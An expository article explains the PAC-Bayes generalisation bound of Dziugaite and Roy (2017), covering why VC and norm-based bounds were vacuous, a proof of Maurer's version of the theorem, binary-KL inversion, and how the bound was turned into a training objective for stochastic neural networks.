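# The PAC-Bayes bound of Dziugaite and Roy and its use as a training objective for stochastic neural networks

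## What does a generalisation bound promise, and why did bounds for large neural networks promise nothing?

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how often a trained classifier will err on new examples. Large neural networks often have many more adjustable weights than training examples, and for such networks the bounds available before 2017 were above 100%, so they ruled out no possible error rate. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) reported bounds well below 100% for networks with up to 2.4 million weights and only 55,000 training images. Dziugaite and Roy obtained them by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct"), which covers a probability distribution over classifiers instead of a single one. The same bound can serve as a training objective for stochastic neural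 networks, which draw new weights from a fixed probability distribution for each prediction.

Dziugaite and Roy used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and grouped the digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The theory assumes that pairs of image and label are drawn from an unknown probability distribution. The *true error* of a classifier is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from that distribution. Nobody can compute it, because the distribution is unknown. The *training error* is the fraction of training examples that the classifier gets wrong, which can be computed by counting.

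Training algorithms minimise a smooth *surrogate loss* instead of that count, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged and so doesn't show which way to move them. Dziugaite and Roy used the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−ys)) / ln 2, where s is the network's score for an image and y is the correct label, +1 or −1. The loss is 0.18 for a correct answer with a score of size 2, 3.07 for a wrong answer with a score of that size, and 1 for a score of exactly 0. The loss on an image is never below its 0-or-1 error, so a small average loss guarantees a small training error. The usual algorithm for minimising the loss is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights step by step on small batches of examples.

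A typical bound has this form:

> With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, true error ≤ B.

The probability is over the random draw of the training sample. With δ = 0.05, the bound B may fail for up to one sample in twenty, and we cannot tell from a sample whether it is one of them. The value of B for a particular trained network is its *certificate*. A certificate of 1 or more is *vacuous*, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A certificate of 0.6 is formally informative, but random guessing already achieves an error rate of 0.5 on a balanced two-class task.

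A generalisation bound assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the framework's only unverifiable assumption, and gives weather prediction as a case where it holds only roughly, for well-separated days. A bound computed on MNIST therefore covers only images from the source that produced MNIST.

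### The cheap alternative: a held-out bound

Suppose a network misclassifies 180 of 10,000 test images that were not used in its training. This is an error rate of 1.8%, the rate Dziugaite and Roy measured for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units. Each test image is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability p, the network's true error rate. If p were 3%, about 300 errors would be normal and 180 or fewer would be very unlikely. The held-out bound is the largest p for which the probability of 180 or fewer errors is at least δ. For δ = 0.05, it is about 2.0%.

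Langford also gives versions that need less computing. One uses the *binary KL divergence*, a measure of how far apart two coin biases are:

KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the binary KL divergence between the test error q and the true error p is at most ln(1/δ)/m, where m is the number of test examples. Here that limit is 0.0003, and the largest p that satisfies it is about 2.15%. A cruder bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/2m) to the test error and gives 3.0%. The gap between the two bounds is widest when errors are rare. With no test errors, the cruder bound gives 1.2% and the binary KL bound gives 0.03%. Dziugaite and Roy use a slightly more cautious form of the binary KL bound, and put its margin over their observed test errors at about 0.005.

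Held-out data therefore makes it easy to get a tight guarantee for a large network, but this requires 10,000 labelled images that cannot be used for training. That is a small loss for MNIST but a serious one where labels are scarce. Langford points out that for some learning problems, training on the extra examples would have reduced the true error from 0.5 to 0. The coin-toss argument also requires the classifier to be fixed before anyone looks at the test images, so the held-out bound cannot guide training. And because the argument applies equally to any classifier, it doesn't explain why a network trained on one set of images should do well on another. A bound computed from the training data might both guide training and provide that explanation, though it would have to compete with the 2% bound that held-out data easily gives.

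### Guarantees for a whole class of networks

The coin-toss argument fails on training data because the algorithm chose the classifier for doing well on those examples. The classical solution is to prove *uniform convergence*, meaning that training error and true error are close for every classifier in a class at once. The guarantee then covers whichever classifier the algorithm picks. The bound on the gap between the two errors grows with the flexibility of the class.

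One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its members can, between them, produce every possible labelling of the set, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points that form a triangle but no set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) studied networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, x). They proved that the VC dimension of networks with W weights in L layers is at most of order WL log W, and constructed networks that nearly reach this bound.

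Suppose a class of classifiers shatters N inputs, the data distribution is uniform over them, and the training sample contains m < N examples. Then some classifier in the class is right on every training input and wrong on every other input. Its training error is 0 and its true error is at least 1 − m/N. A bound that covers every classifier in the class under every distribution, and depends only on training error, therefore cannot be lower than 1 − m/N when training error is 0. Dziugaite and Roy note that the VC dimension of a neural network is typically at least its number of weights. Their 600-unit network has about 471,000 weights, so with 55,000 training images the bound is at least 0.88, far worse than guessing. The best known upper limit on the network's VC dimension was 26 million. The standard formulas have a penalty that grows roughly with the square root of VC dimension over sample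 size, so they give error bounds many times greater than 1. Even a network with 72 hidden units has more weights than there are training images, since 784 pixels times 72 units makes 56,448 weights in the first layer alone.

This is a worst-case argument. The perverse classifier exists somewhere in the class, but SGD may never find classifiers like it. If training could reach only a small, well-behaved subset of networks, the classical theory would apply to that subset.

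### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this hope by replacing the labels of a training set with random ones and training as before. Their main data set was CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so guessing is right 10% of the time. The table gives accuracies in per cent for training without data augmentation or weight decay, two common ways to reduce overfitting.

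| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

The random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, with the same optimiser settings. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

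Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n distinct points in d dimensions. The network uses d weights to project the points onto a line, where they land at n different places, and another n weights to give each of n hidden units a threshold just below one of those places. The first unit then responds to all n points, the second to all but the lowest, and so on. The outputs form a triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, so for any labels there are n output weights that produce them. For 55,000 MNIST images this takes 110,784 weights.

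The two runs considerably weaken the hope that training can reach only a small subset of functions. They use the same architecture, size and optimiser, and differ only in the labels. A guarantee that depends only on those shared features and the training error must therefore give nearly the same error bound for both runs, and for the random labels that bound has to be at least 90%. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that if the effective class were simple, the training error on random labels would have been high, and it was not. They rightly add that this does not contradict the classical theorems. A worst-case guarantee requires a simple class, but a network may do well on natural images without such a class.

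Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the experiment is not puzzling, because a high-order polynomial behaves the same way if its higher coefficients are penalised more heavily. It can fit pure noise, but it fits a simple curve when the data allow one. On this view, the old bounds are wrong to penalise a model for everything it could have fitted. Wilson agrees that VC dimension fails here, and recommends PAC-Bayes bounds, among others, because they depend on which solutions are likely rather than how many are possible. This diagnosis of the old bounds seems right, but it leaves open whether the newer ones give useful numbers for a particular network.

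### Bounds that measure the weights

Another candidate in 2017 was a bound based on the size of the weights, which might matter more than their number. Bounds of this type usually use *Rademacher complexity*, which is calculated by assigning each training example +1 or −1 by coin toss, finding the classifier in the class that agrees best with the tosses, and averaging its agreement over many rounds. A value near 0 means that the class cannot fit noise. For an unrestricted class of large networks, the value is close to 1, as the random-label runs suggest, and the bound is useless. But a class restricted to networks with small weights might have a much lower value, and many theorists believed that such bounds explained generalisation at least qualitatively.

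Dziugaite and Roy put numbers to this in an appendix. They measured weights by the *path norm*, φ: for every route from an input pixel through a hidden unit to the output, multiply the absolute values of the weights along it, then add up the products. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it changes neither the network's function nor its path norm, which makes this a fairer yardstick than raw weight size. The bound they evaluated is

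true error ≤ margin error + 2L × (Rademacher complexity) + √(ln(2/δ)/2m).

The margin error counts each mistake in full and partly counts any correct answer whose score is below 1/L. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro showed that the complexity of a two-layer network is at most 4φ√(ln(2D)/m) times the largest pixel value, where φ is the path norm, D is the number of pixels and m is the number of images. For 55,000 images of 784 pixels with values up to 1, this is about 0.046φ. At L = 1, the middle term alone exceeds 1 once φ is above about 11. The usual random starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.04, already give a path norm of several hundred.

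Dziugaite and Roy had to shrink the standard deviation of the starting weights to 0.0001 to get a nonvacuous bound even briefly. They also picked the best L after the fact without correcting for the choice, which makes the bound look better than it should. For a 600-unit network, the bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first epoch (one pass through the training data), before the training error had dropped appreciably below chance. The margins grew during training, but the path norm grew much faster. Penalising the path norm helped only when the penalty was strong enough to keep the training error at about 20% or 30%, and even then the error guaranteed by the bound was no better than chance.

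They noted that better norm-based bounds might exist, and later results are mixed. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed settings in which two-sided uniform convergence gives a guarantee no better than 1 − ε, even when applied only to the classifiers that gradient descent outputs, all of which have test error below ε. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) still describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous. However, Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, report values below 1 for networks with one hidden layer and more weights than examples. They also use a path norm, but measure the hidden weights by their distance from where training started, which is often far smaller than their size. The failure in 2017 was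 therefore limited to the bounds then available for such networks. The starting point of training also matters in the PAC-Bayes approach.

### Distributions in place of single networks

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to stochastic neural networks, which draw new weights at random for every prediction. For example, a network might have one weight w, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and predict the sign of wx for an input x. About 2.3% of the draws are negative, so for a positive x the network answers +1 about 97.7% of the time. The network's true error is the average of the true errors given by each draw of w.

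The *prior*, P, is a distribution over classifiers, chosen before seeing the data used to evaluate the bound. Langford puts the word in quotation marks because the distribution need not express anybody's belief, and Roy and Džiugaitė's slides on the same work, *Deep Neural Networks* (2017), allow priors that are "even nonsense". A bad prior makes the bound larger, but the bound still holds. In one of Langford's examples, the rule "it never rains" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If those are test days, a two-sided interval for the rule's true error rate with δ = 0.1 has an upper end of 0.50. If they are training days, and the forecaster gave this rule a prior weight of 0.1 in advance, the upper end rises to 0.54 because the forecaster could have chosen another rule after seeing the data.

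The *posterior*, Q, is the distribution one chooses after seeing the data. Any procedure may produce it, including SGD, so it need not follow from Bayes' rule. In the rain example, a posterior might give "it never rains" a weight of 0.7 and divide the rest among rules that did nearly as well.

The *KL divergence*, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the average, over draws from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of Q's probability to P's. Take eight classifiers with prior probability 1/8 each. A posterior that puts everything on one of them has a divergence of ln 8, or 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If four of the eight fit the data equally well, a posterior spread evenly over those four has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this divergence as the penalty for adapting to the data. In the PAC-Bayes theorem,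 it takes the place of the VC dimension in older bounds. The weights of a real network vary continuously, so a posterior concentrated on one exact setting has an infinite divergence from any Gaussian prior. This is why Dziugaite and Roy needed a network with random weights, and why their guarantee does not directly cover the single network that SGD returned.

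## What does the PAC-Bayes theorem say, and why is it true?

The PAC-Bayes theorem limits how far the true error of a stochastic neural network can lie above its training error. The limit depends on the KL divergence of the posterior Q from the prior P. Let ê(w) be the training error of the network with weights w and e(w) its true error, and let ê(Q) and e(Q) be the averages of these two errors over draws from Q. The theorem measures the gap between ê(Q) and e(Q) with the binary KL divergence from the held-out bound, written here in lower case, kl, to keep it apart from KL(Q‖P). For any prior P fixed in advance:

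> With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every posterior Q satisfies
> kl(ê(Q) ‖ e(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Dziugaite and Roy use this form and credit it to a 2001 report by Langford and Seeger. The original theorem, from McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, had a square root in place of the binary KL. Langford, Seeger and Megiddo, in *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, quote it as

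e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln m + 2) / (2m − 1)).

The right-hand side of the binary KL version limits the binary KL divergence between the training error and the true error, which grows as the true error rises further above the training error. This limit exceeds the held-out limit of ln(1/δ)/m by roughly (KL(Q‖P) + ln m)/m, because the network is evaluated on the same examples it was trained on. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and KL(Q‖P) = 500 nats, the limit is 0.0512, compared with 0.0003 for held-out data.

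Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, reduced the budget slightly, to

(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m,

for samples of at least eight examples. The saving matters little when the KL divergence runs to hundreds of nats, but it is considerable in terms of δ. Maurer gives the example of a sample of 10,000 for which the older theorem guarantees some error bound with a failure probability of 1 in 100. The new theorem guarantees the same bound with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000.

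### The proof

The proof of Maurer's version is short. It uses one quantity throughout, the gap for a single network multiplied by the sample size:

g(w) = m · kl(ê(w) ‖ e(w)).

To prove the theorem, we must bound the average of g over Q. This is difficult because Q depends on the data, so it may give more weight to networks whose training errors are low by luck. The average over P is much easier to bound because P does not depend on the data.

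**Change of measure.** For any function g and any posterior Q,

average of g under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of exp(g) under P).

The proof is short for a finite set of classifiers. The average of exp(g) under P is the sum of P(w)exp(g(w)) over all w, and dropping the classifiers to which Q gives no probability cannot increase it. For each of the others, P(w) equals Q(w)exp(−ln(Q(w)/P(w))), so the remaining sum is the average of exp(g(w) − ln(Q(w)/P(w))) under Q. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and the average of this exponent is the average of g under Q minus KL(Q‖P). Taking logarithms gives the result. For continuous weights, densities replace the probabilities.

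Take eight classifiers with a uniform prior again, and let g be 5 for one of them and 0 for the rest. A posterior concentrated on that one has an average g of 5 and a KL divergence of 2.08. The average of exp(g) under P is (148.4 + 7)/8 = 19.4, whose logarithm is 2.97. The inequality becomes 5 ≤ 5.05, so it is nearly tight. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) credits the general result to Donsker and Varadhan and shows that equality holds when Q is the prior reweighted in proportion to exp(g). The inequality therefore cannot be improved for all posteriors at once.

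**The exponential moment.** The posterior now appears only in the KL term, and the task is to show that the average of exp(g) under P is rarely large. Consider one fixed network with true error p. By the coin-toss argument, it makes k training errors with probability C(m,k) p^k (1 − p)^(m−k), where C(m,k) counts the ways of choosing k examples out of m. From the definition of the binary KL,

exp(m · kl(k/m ‖ p)) = (k/m)^k (1 − k/m)^(m−k) / (p^k (1 − p)^(m−k)).

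When we multiply the two expressions to compute the average over samples, the factors containing p cancel. The average of exp(g) is the sum, over k from 0 to m, of

C(m,k) (k/m)^k (1 − k/m)^(m−k).

This cancellation is why the binary KL is used to measure the gap. The result is the same for every data distribution and every network with a true error strictly between 0 and 1, so the bound can be applied without knowing the distribution or the true error.

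Each term of the sum is the probability that a coin with bias k/m lands heads exactly k times in m tosses. No term exceeds 1, so the sum is at most m + 1, the constant in Langford's tutorial version of the theorem. Maurer uses Stirling's formula for factorials to show that the sum lies between √m and 2√m. For m = 10,000 the sum is at most about 127, while the m + 1 bound gives 10,001. Maurer also shows that the upper bound holds for losses that take any value between 0 and 1, because a 0-or-1 loss with the same mean always has the larger exponential moment.

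Since the limit of 2√m holds for each network, it also holds on average over networks drawn from P. We can take the two averages in either order, so if Z is the average of exp(g) under P for a given training sample, the average of Z over training samples is at most 2√m.

**Markov's inequality.** A quantity that is never negative exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, Z is at most 2√m/δ. Substituting this into the change of measure gives, for every Q,

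average of m · kl(ê(w) ‖ e(w)) under Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ).

The left-hand side averages the gap over Q, but the theorem bounds the gap between the averages ê(Q) and e(Q). Because the binary KL is jointly convex in its two arguments, this gap is at most the average gap. Dividing by m completes the proof.

Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step. The √m is hard to remove because the exponential moment is at least √m when the loss is 0 or 1. Maurer concludes that a proof without the √m, if there is one, would need a completely different approach. Some bounds shrink or eliminate the logarithm of m, but they multiply KL(Q‖P) by a constant above 1, which is a bad tradeoff when the KL term is the larger one.

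The proof also works with other convex functions of the two errors in place of the binary KL. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) describes this general theorem, in which each function has its own exponential moment. Alquier reports that none of these functions seems to give a smaller bound on average than the binary KL, if the ln(2√m) term is ignored.

### Why the prior must be fixed and the posterior need not be

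The prior P must be independent of the data for the proof to exchange the average over samples with the average over networks. The limit of 2√m applies to a network chosen before the sample. If P changes with the sample, we can no longer draw a network first and then average over samples with that network held fixed.

Without this condition, the theorem can fail badly. Suppose that a network has memorised 10,000 images whose labels came from coin tosses, so its training error is 0 and its true error is 0.5. If we centre a very narrow prior on the trained weights and use the same distribution as the posterior, the KL divergence is 0, and Maurer's formula with δ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.0008 on the true error. The proof requires the average of Z to be at most 200, but here Z would be about 2 to the power 10,000 on every such sample.

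The prior must be independent only of the data used to evaluate the bound, so it can be learned from separate data. One can also fix several priors in advance and choose the best one after seeing the evaluation data, as long as the failure probabilities assigned to them add up to at most δ.

The posterior Q may depend on the training data. The proof uses probability only to show that Z is at most 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, and Z depends on the sample and the prior but not on Q. When Z satisfies this bound, the remaining steps are inequalities that hold for every distribution Q, including one found by a long search using the training data. On other samples, the guarantee may fail for some posteriors, and a search may well find them. But the probability of drawing such a sample is at most δ, however long the search.

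This is the main practical difference from the held-out bound. If we compute a held-out bound for each of 1,000 networks and keep the lowest, each bound has its own chance of failing, so we have to correct for computing 1,000 of them. With the PAC-Bayes theorem, we can adjust the posterior to reduce the bound as many times as we like, and the smallest value we find is valid without any correction. We can therefore use the bound as a training objective.

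### A finite class of classifiers

The theorem is easiest to compare with older results when there are only N classifiers and the prior gives each of them probability 1/N. A posterior concentrated on one classifier then has a KL divergence of ln N, and Maurer's budget becomes

(ln N + ln(2√m/δ)) / m.

The older way to prove such a result uses the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. If we allow each classifier a failure probability of δ/N, the coin-toss argument holds for all N classifiers at once with a budget of ln(N/δ)/m. The PAC-Bayes budget is larger by only ln(2√m)/m, or 0.0005 for 10,000 examples. Langford finds it somewhat surprising that extending the guarantee from single classifiers to every distribution over them increases the budget so little.

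The bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so a much larger class can raise it only slightly. In one of Alquier's examples, the best of 100 classifiers has a training error of 0.26 on 1,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, the square-root form of the union bound limits its true error to 0.322. With a million classifiers and the same training error, the limit would be 0.352.

Neural networks are far beyond this range. Alquier's second example is a network with 100 hidden units for images of 100 by 100 pixels. Each of its 1,000,100 weights is either +1 or −1, so the class contains 2 to the power 1,000,100 networks and ln N is about 693,000. For 10,000 examples and a training error of 0, the square-root formula gives an error bound of about 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, which does not match the formula there.) The PAC-Bayes theorem gives no better bound for a posterior concentrated on one network.

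A posterior that spreads over many networks can give a much tighter bound. Langford and colleagues note that with a uniform prior, the KL divergence is ln N minus the entropy of the posterior, which measures how widely the posterior spreads. Suppose that the training data determine 1,508 of the weights in Alquier's network, and that the other 998,592 can take either sign without causing any training errors. A posterior that fixes the 1,508 weights and gives each of the others either sign with equal probability has a KL divergence of 1,508 × ln 2, or 1,045 nats. Maurer's version then limits its true error to 0.10. The free weights add nothing to the divergence because they have the same distribution under the posterior as under the prior, so the bound does not depend on the total number of weights.

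The example shows how a bound can be informative for a network with 100 times as many weights as training examples, though whether real networks leave so many weights free is an empirical question. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) describes the same advantage for posteriors that spread over exponentially many models with similar training errors.

The prior can assign more probability to some classifiers than to others. If the posterior is concentrated on a single classifier c, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(c)), which McAllester interprets as the description length of c. The bound is therefore tighter for classifiers with higher prior probability. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, raising the probability of some classifiers lowers that of others and loosens their bounds.

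### From the budget to an error rate

The theorem limits a divergence, and to obtain a certificate we have to turn this into a limit on the true error. For a training error q and a budget c, the inverse of the binary KL is

kl⁻¹(q | c) = the largest p between 0 and 1 for which kl(q ‖ p) ≤ c.

Take m = 10,000 training examples, a training error of 0.02, a KL divergence of 500 nats and δ = 0.05. In Langford and Seeger's version, ln(m/δ) is 12.2, so the budget is 512.2/9,999 = 0.0512. At p = 0.10,

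kl(0.02 ‖ 0.10) = 0.02 ln(0.02/0.10) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.90) = −0.0322 + 0.0835 = 0.0513,

which is almost exactly the budget. The certificate is therefore about 0.10: with probability at least 0.95, the stochastic network errs on no more than about 10% of new examples. Maurer's version has a budget of 0.0508 and gives 0.0995. The 500 nats account for nearly all of the budget in both cases, so a much better certificate would require a posterior closer to the prior or more examples.

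There is no simple formula for the inverse, but Newton's method finds it quickly. From a current guess p, the next guess is

p − (kl(q ‖ p) − c) / ((1 − q)/(1 − p) − q/p),

where the denominator is the slope of the binary KL with respect to p. (In Dziugaite and Roy's appendix, a misprint puts c in place of p in the numerator.) They start from the value q + √(c/2), explained below, and take five steps. In the example, the guesses run from 0.180 to 0.107 to 0.100, and the third step changes the result by less than 0.0001. To the right of q, the binary KL rises ever more steeply, so each guess stays at or above the true inverse. Stopping early therefore gives a certificate that is slightly too large but still valid.

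### The Pinsker relaxation

The starting value comes from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q ‖ p) ≥ 2(p − q)². If the binary KL is at most c, then 2(p − q)² is at most c too, and so

p ≤ q + √(c/2).

The cruder held-out bound is this relaxation with c = ln(1/δ)/m. The relaxation is easy to differentiate, but in the example it gives 0.02 + √(0.0512/2) = 0.18, while the inverse gives 0.10. McAllester's original square-root theorem also gives 0.18 because it has almost the same form.

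The slope of the binary KL shows where the looseness comes from. At a point t between q and p, the slope simplifies to

(t − q) / (t(1 − t)).

The denominator t(1 − t) is the variance of a single toss of a coin with bias t, which is at most 1/4. The slope is therefore at least 4(t − q), and integrating it from q to p gives 2(p − q)², which proves Pinsker's inequality. The relaxation uses 1/4 in place of the variance, which is nearly exact for error rates near 0.5. For an error rate of 0.05, the variance is 0.0475, about a fifth of 1/4, so a large gap between training error and true error is much less likely than the relaxation implies.

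With the budget held at 0.0512, the two methods compare as follows:

| Training error | Bound by inversion | Bound by Pinsker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.160 |
| 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| 0.10 | 0.222 | 0.260 |
| 0.50 | 0.656 | 0.660 |

Pinsker's inequality adds 0.160 to the training error in every row, while inversion adds between 0.050 and 0.156. At a training error of 0, the inverse has a formula, 1 − exp(−c), which is close to c when c is small, while Pinsker's inequality gives √(c/2). So if the number of examples grew fourfold and the KL divergence stayed the same, the inverted bound would fall to about a quarter of its value and the Pinsker bound to about half. Alquier stresses this difference because it is largest at zero training error, which deep networks can often reach.

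The relaxed bound is easier to optimise, however, when the budget is large, as it may be early in a search for a good posterior. The binary KL grows without limit as p approaches 1, so its inverse stays below 1 for any training error below 1, but the inverse flattens out as the budget grows. With a training error of 0.02 and a budget of 4, inversion gives a bound of 0.985, and reducing the budget by 0.1 lowers it by less than 0.002. The relaxed bound is 1.43, and the same reduction lowers it by 0.018. The relaxed bound therefore gives a gradient-based optimiser a much larger gradient to follow, as Dziugaite and Roy point out. They use it during the search and invert the binary KL only for the final certificate. Later objectives use other relaxations, such as the one in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), which takes the smaller of Pinsker's bound and a second upper limit on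 the inverse.

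## How did Dziugaite and Roy turn the theorem into a training objective?

In 1999, McAllester proposed training a classifier by searching for the posterior with the lowest PAC-Bayes bound, but nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy built on methods that others had developed for much smaller networks and turned the search into a problem they could approach using gradient descent.

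### Earlier distributions over weights

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) treated training as the task of sending a short message. The sender knows the inputs and correct outputs of all the training examples, while the receiver knows only the inputs. The sender sends a network's weights and then, for each example, the correction that turns the network's output into the correct one. A better fit shortens the corrections, but the weights may then take more bits to describe. By the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one with the shortest total message.

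Describing every weight to many decimal places wastes bits if the network works equally well with rough values. Hinton and van Camp therefore gave each weight a Gaussian distribution Q with its own mean and variance. They showed that the expected net message length for such a noisy weight is only the KL divergence of Q from a prior P that the sender and receiver both know. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q, then encodes w in −ln P(w) nats plus a constant for the rounding. Once the receiver has worked out the correct outputs, they can rerun the sender's learning algorithm, recover Q and read off the random bits, which amount to −ln Q(w) nats plus the same constant. Subtracting these from the message length leaves ln(Q(w)/P(w)) nats, and the average of this over Q is the KL divergence. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back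 Coding*, credit this "bits-back" coding to Wallace in 1990.

The resulting objective was the scaled average squared error plus the KL divergence. Hinton and van Camp used it to train a network with 4 hidden units and 521 weights on 105 peptide molecules, each described by 128 numbers. On 420 test molecules, the network's squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the mean. This ratio was 0.967 without the KL penalty and 0.317 with the best ordinary weight decay.

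When Hinton and van Camp applied the full KL penalty from the start, the weights quickly became equal and the network predicted the mean for every molecule. To avoid this, they multiplied the KL term by a factor that rose in steps from 0.05 to 1. The network that always predicted the mean still had the shortest description, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of coding the weights. They also fitted the prior to the weights during training and did not count the bits needed to transmit it. The PAC-Bayes theorem would require a correction for this, but they were not trying to compute an error bound.

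In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed such bounds in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* for networks with two hidden units. They used 100 training examples for a synthetic problem and 200 for a task from ADULT, a set of census records. After training an ordinary network, they held all but one weight fixed and searched for the noise variance in that weight that lowered training accuracy by a set amount, either 1 or 5 percentage points. They repeated this for each weight. Adding noise to all the weights at once lowered accuracy further, so they scaled every variance by a common factor until the total drop matched the target. This gave a mean-field posterior, in which the weights are independent, with little noise in the sensitive weights and more in the others. Its certificates were below 1, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best available bound for the ordinary network.

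This method does not scale to large networks. The main reason, according to Dziugaite and Roy, is that a single weight often has a negligible effect on the training error. Suppose 1,000 weights each contribute a thousandth of a network's score. Removing one of them will rarely change a predicted label, so the test can hardly distinguish it from a weight with no influence, even though the network needs the 1,000 weights together. Testing one weight at a time is therefore a poor way to find out which weights tolerate noise when all of them are noisy at once.

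Langford and Caruana had noted that the theorem covers every Gaussian posterior, so one may optimise the posterior in any way. They varied only the total amount of noise. Dziugaite and Roy adjusted all the means and variances together by gradient descent. They expected to find a broad posterior with a low training error because their working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only where a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them.

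### From the theorem to the objective

The exact problem is to choose the distribution Q that minimises

kl⁻¹(ê(Q) | B), where B = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Here B is the budget from Langford and Seeger's version of the theorem. Dziugaite and Roy simplified this problem in several steps.

Dziugaite and Roy first restricted Q to Gaussians N(w, s), where w lists the means of the weights and s their variances. For their 600-unit network, this reduces the search from all possible distributions to about 942,000 numbers, two for each weight. The bound remains valid, but it will be looser than necessary if the best posterior lies outside this family, for example because its weights are correlated.

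Next they replaced the training error ê(Q) with the average logistic loss, ĕ(Q). Averaging over Gaussian noise does make ê(Q) a smooth function of w and s, but the average is too expensive to compute exactly. We can only sample networks from Q, and for a single network the count of errors gives no useful gradient, while the logistic loss does. (The paper defines the 0-or-1 loss as 1 when sign(ŷ) = y, where ŷ is the network's score. This would count correct answers, so the condition should be sign(ŷ) ≠ y.)

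The theorem requires losses between 0 and 1, but the logistic loss can exceed 1. This causes no problem here, because Dziugaite and Roy apply the theorem only to the classification error and then replace ê(Q) with ĕ(Q), which is at least as large. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues later capped a similar loss and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1 in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020), so the theorem applies to their training loss itself. But the rescaled loss may be smaller than the classification error, so they had to bound that error separately after training.

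Pinsker's inequality then replaces the inverse of the binary KL, and the quantity to minimise becomes

ĕ(Q) + √(B/2).

The prior P is also Gaussian, so the KL divergence has an exact formula. Dziugaite and Roy centred P at w₀, the random weights from which SGD started. This is valid because they drew w₀ without looking at the data. The KL term then penalises only how far training has moved the weights, not the size of their random starting values. They report much better bounds than with a prior centred at zero, and they attribute the gain to network symmetries, which are the many different settings of the weights that compute the same function.

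### Choosing the prior variance after training

Every weight has the same variance λ under the prior, and no single value of λ suits all networks. The prior penalises even modest changes to the weights if λ is too small, and penalises weights that need to be precise if λ is too large. These penalties add up over all the weights, so the total can be large. With the posterior held fixed, doubling λ from its best value would add about 45,000 nats to the KL divergence of the 600-unit network, although the posterior could adapt and remove much of this increase.

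One can still choose the variance after training, from a list fixed in advance, by dividing δ among the entries of the list. Langford and Caruana had chosen their prior variance in this way, and Dziugaite and Roy did the same with the list

λ = c · exp(−j/b), for j = 1, 2, 3, and so on.

The constant c is an upper limit on the variance, and b sets the spacing of the list. With b = 100, each value is about 1% smaller than the one before. The bound for the j-th value may fail with probability 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to δ because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The paper omits δ from the formula for this probability and prints the wrong index. Dziugaite's doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning* (2018), corrects the index but still omits δ. The objective has δ in the right place.

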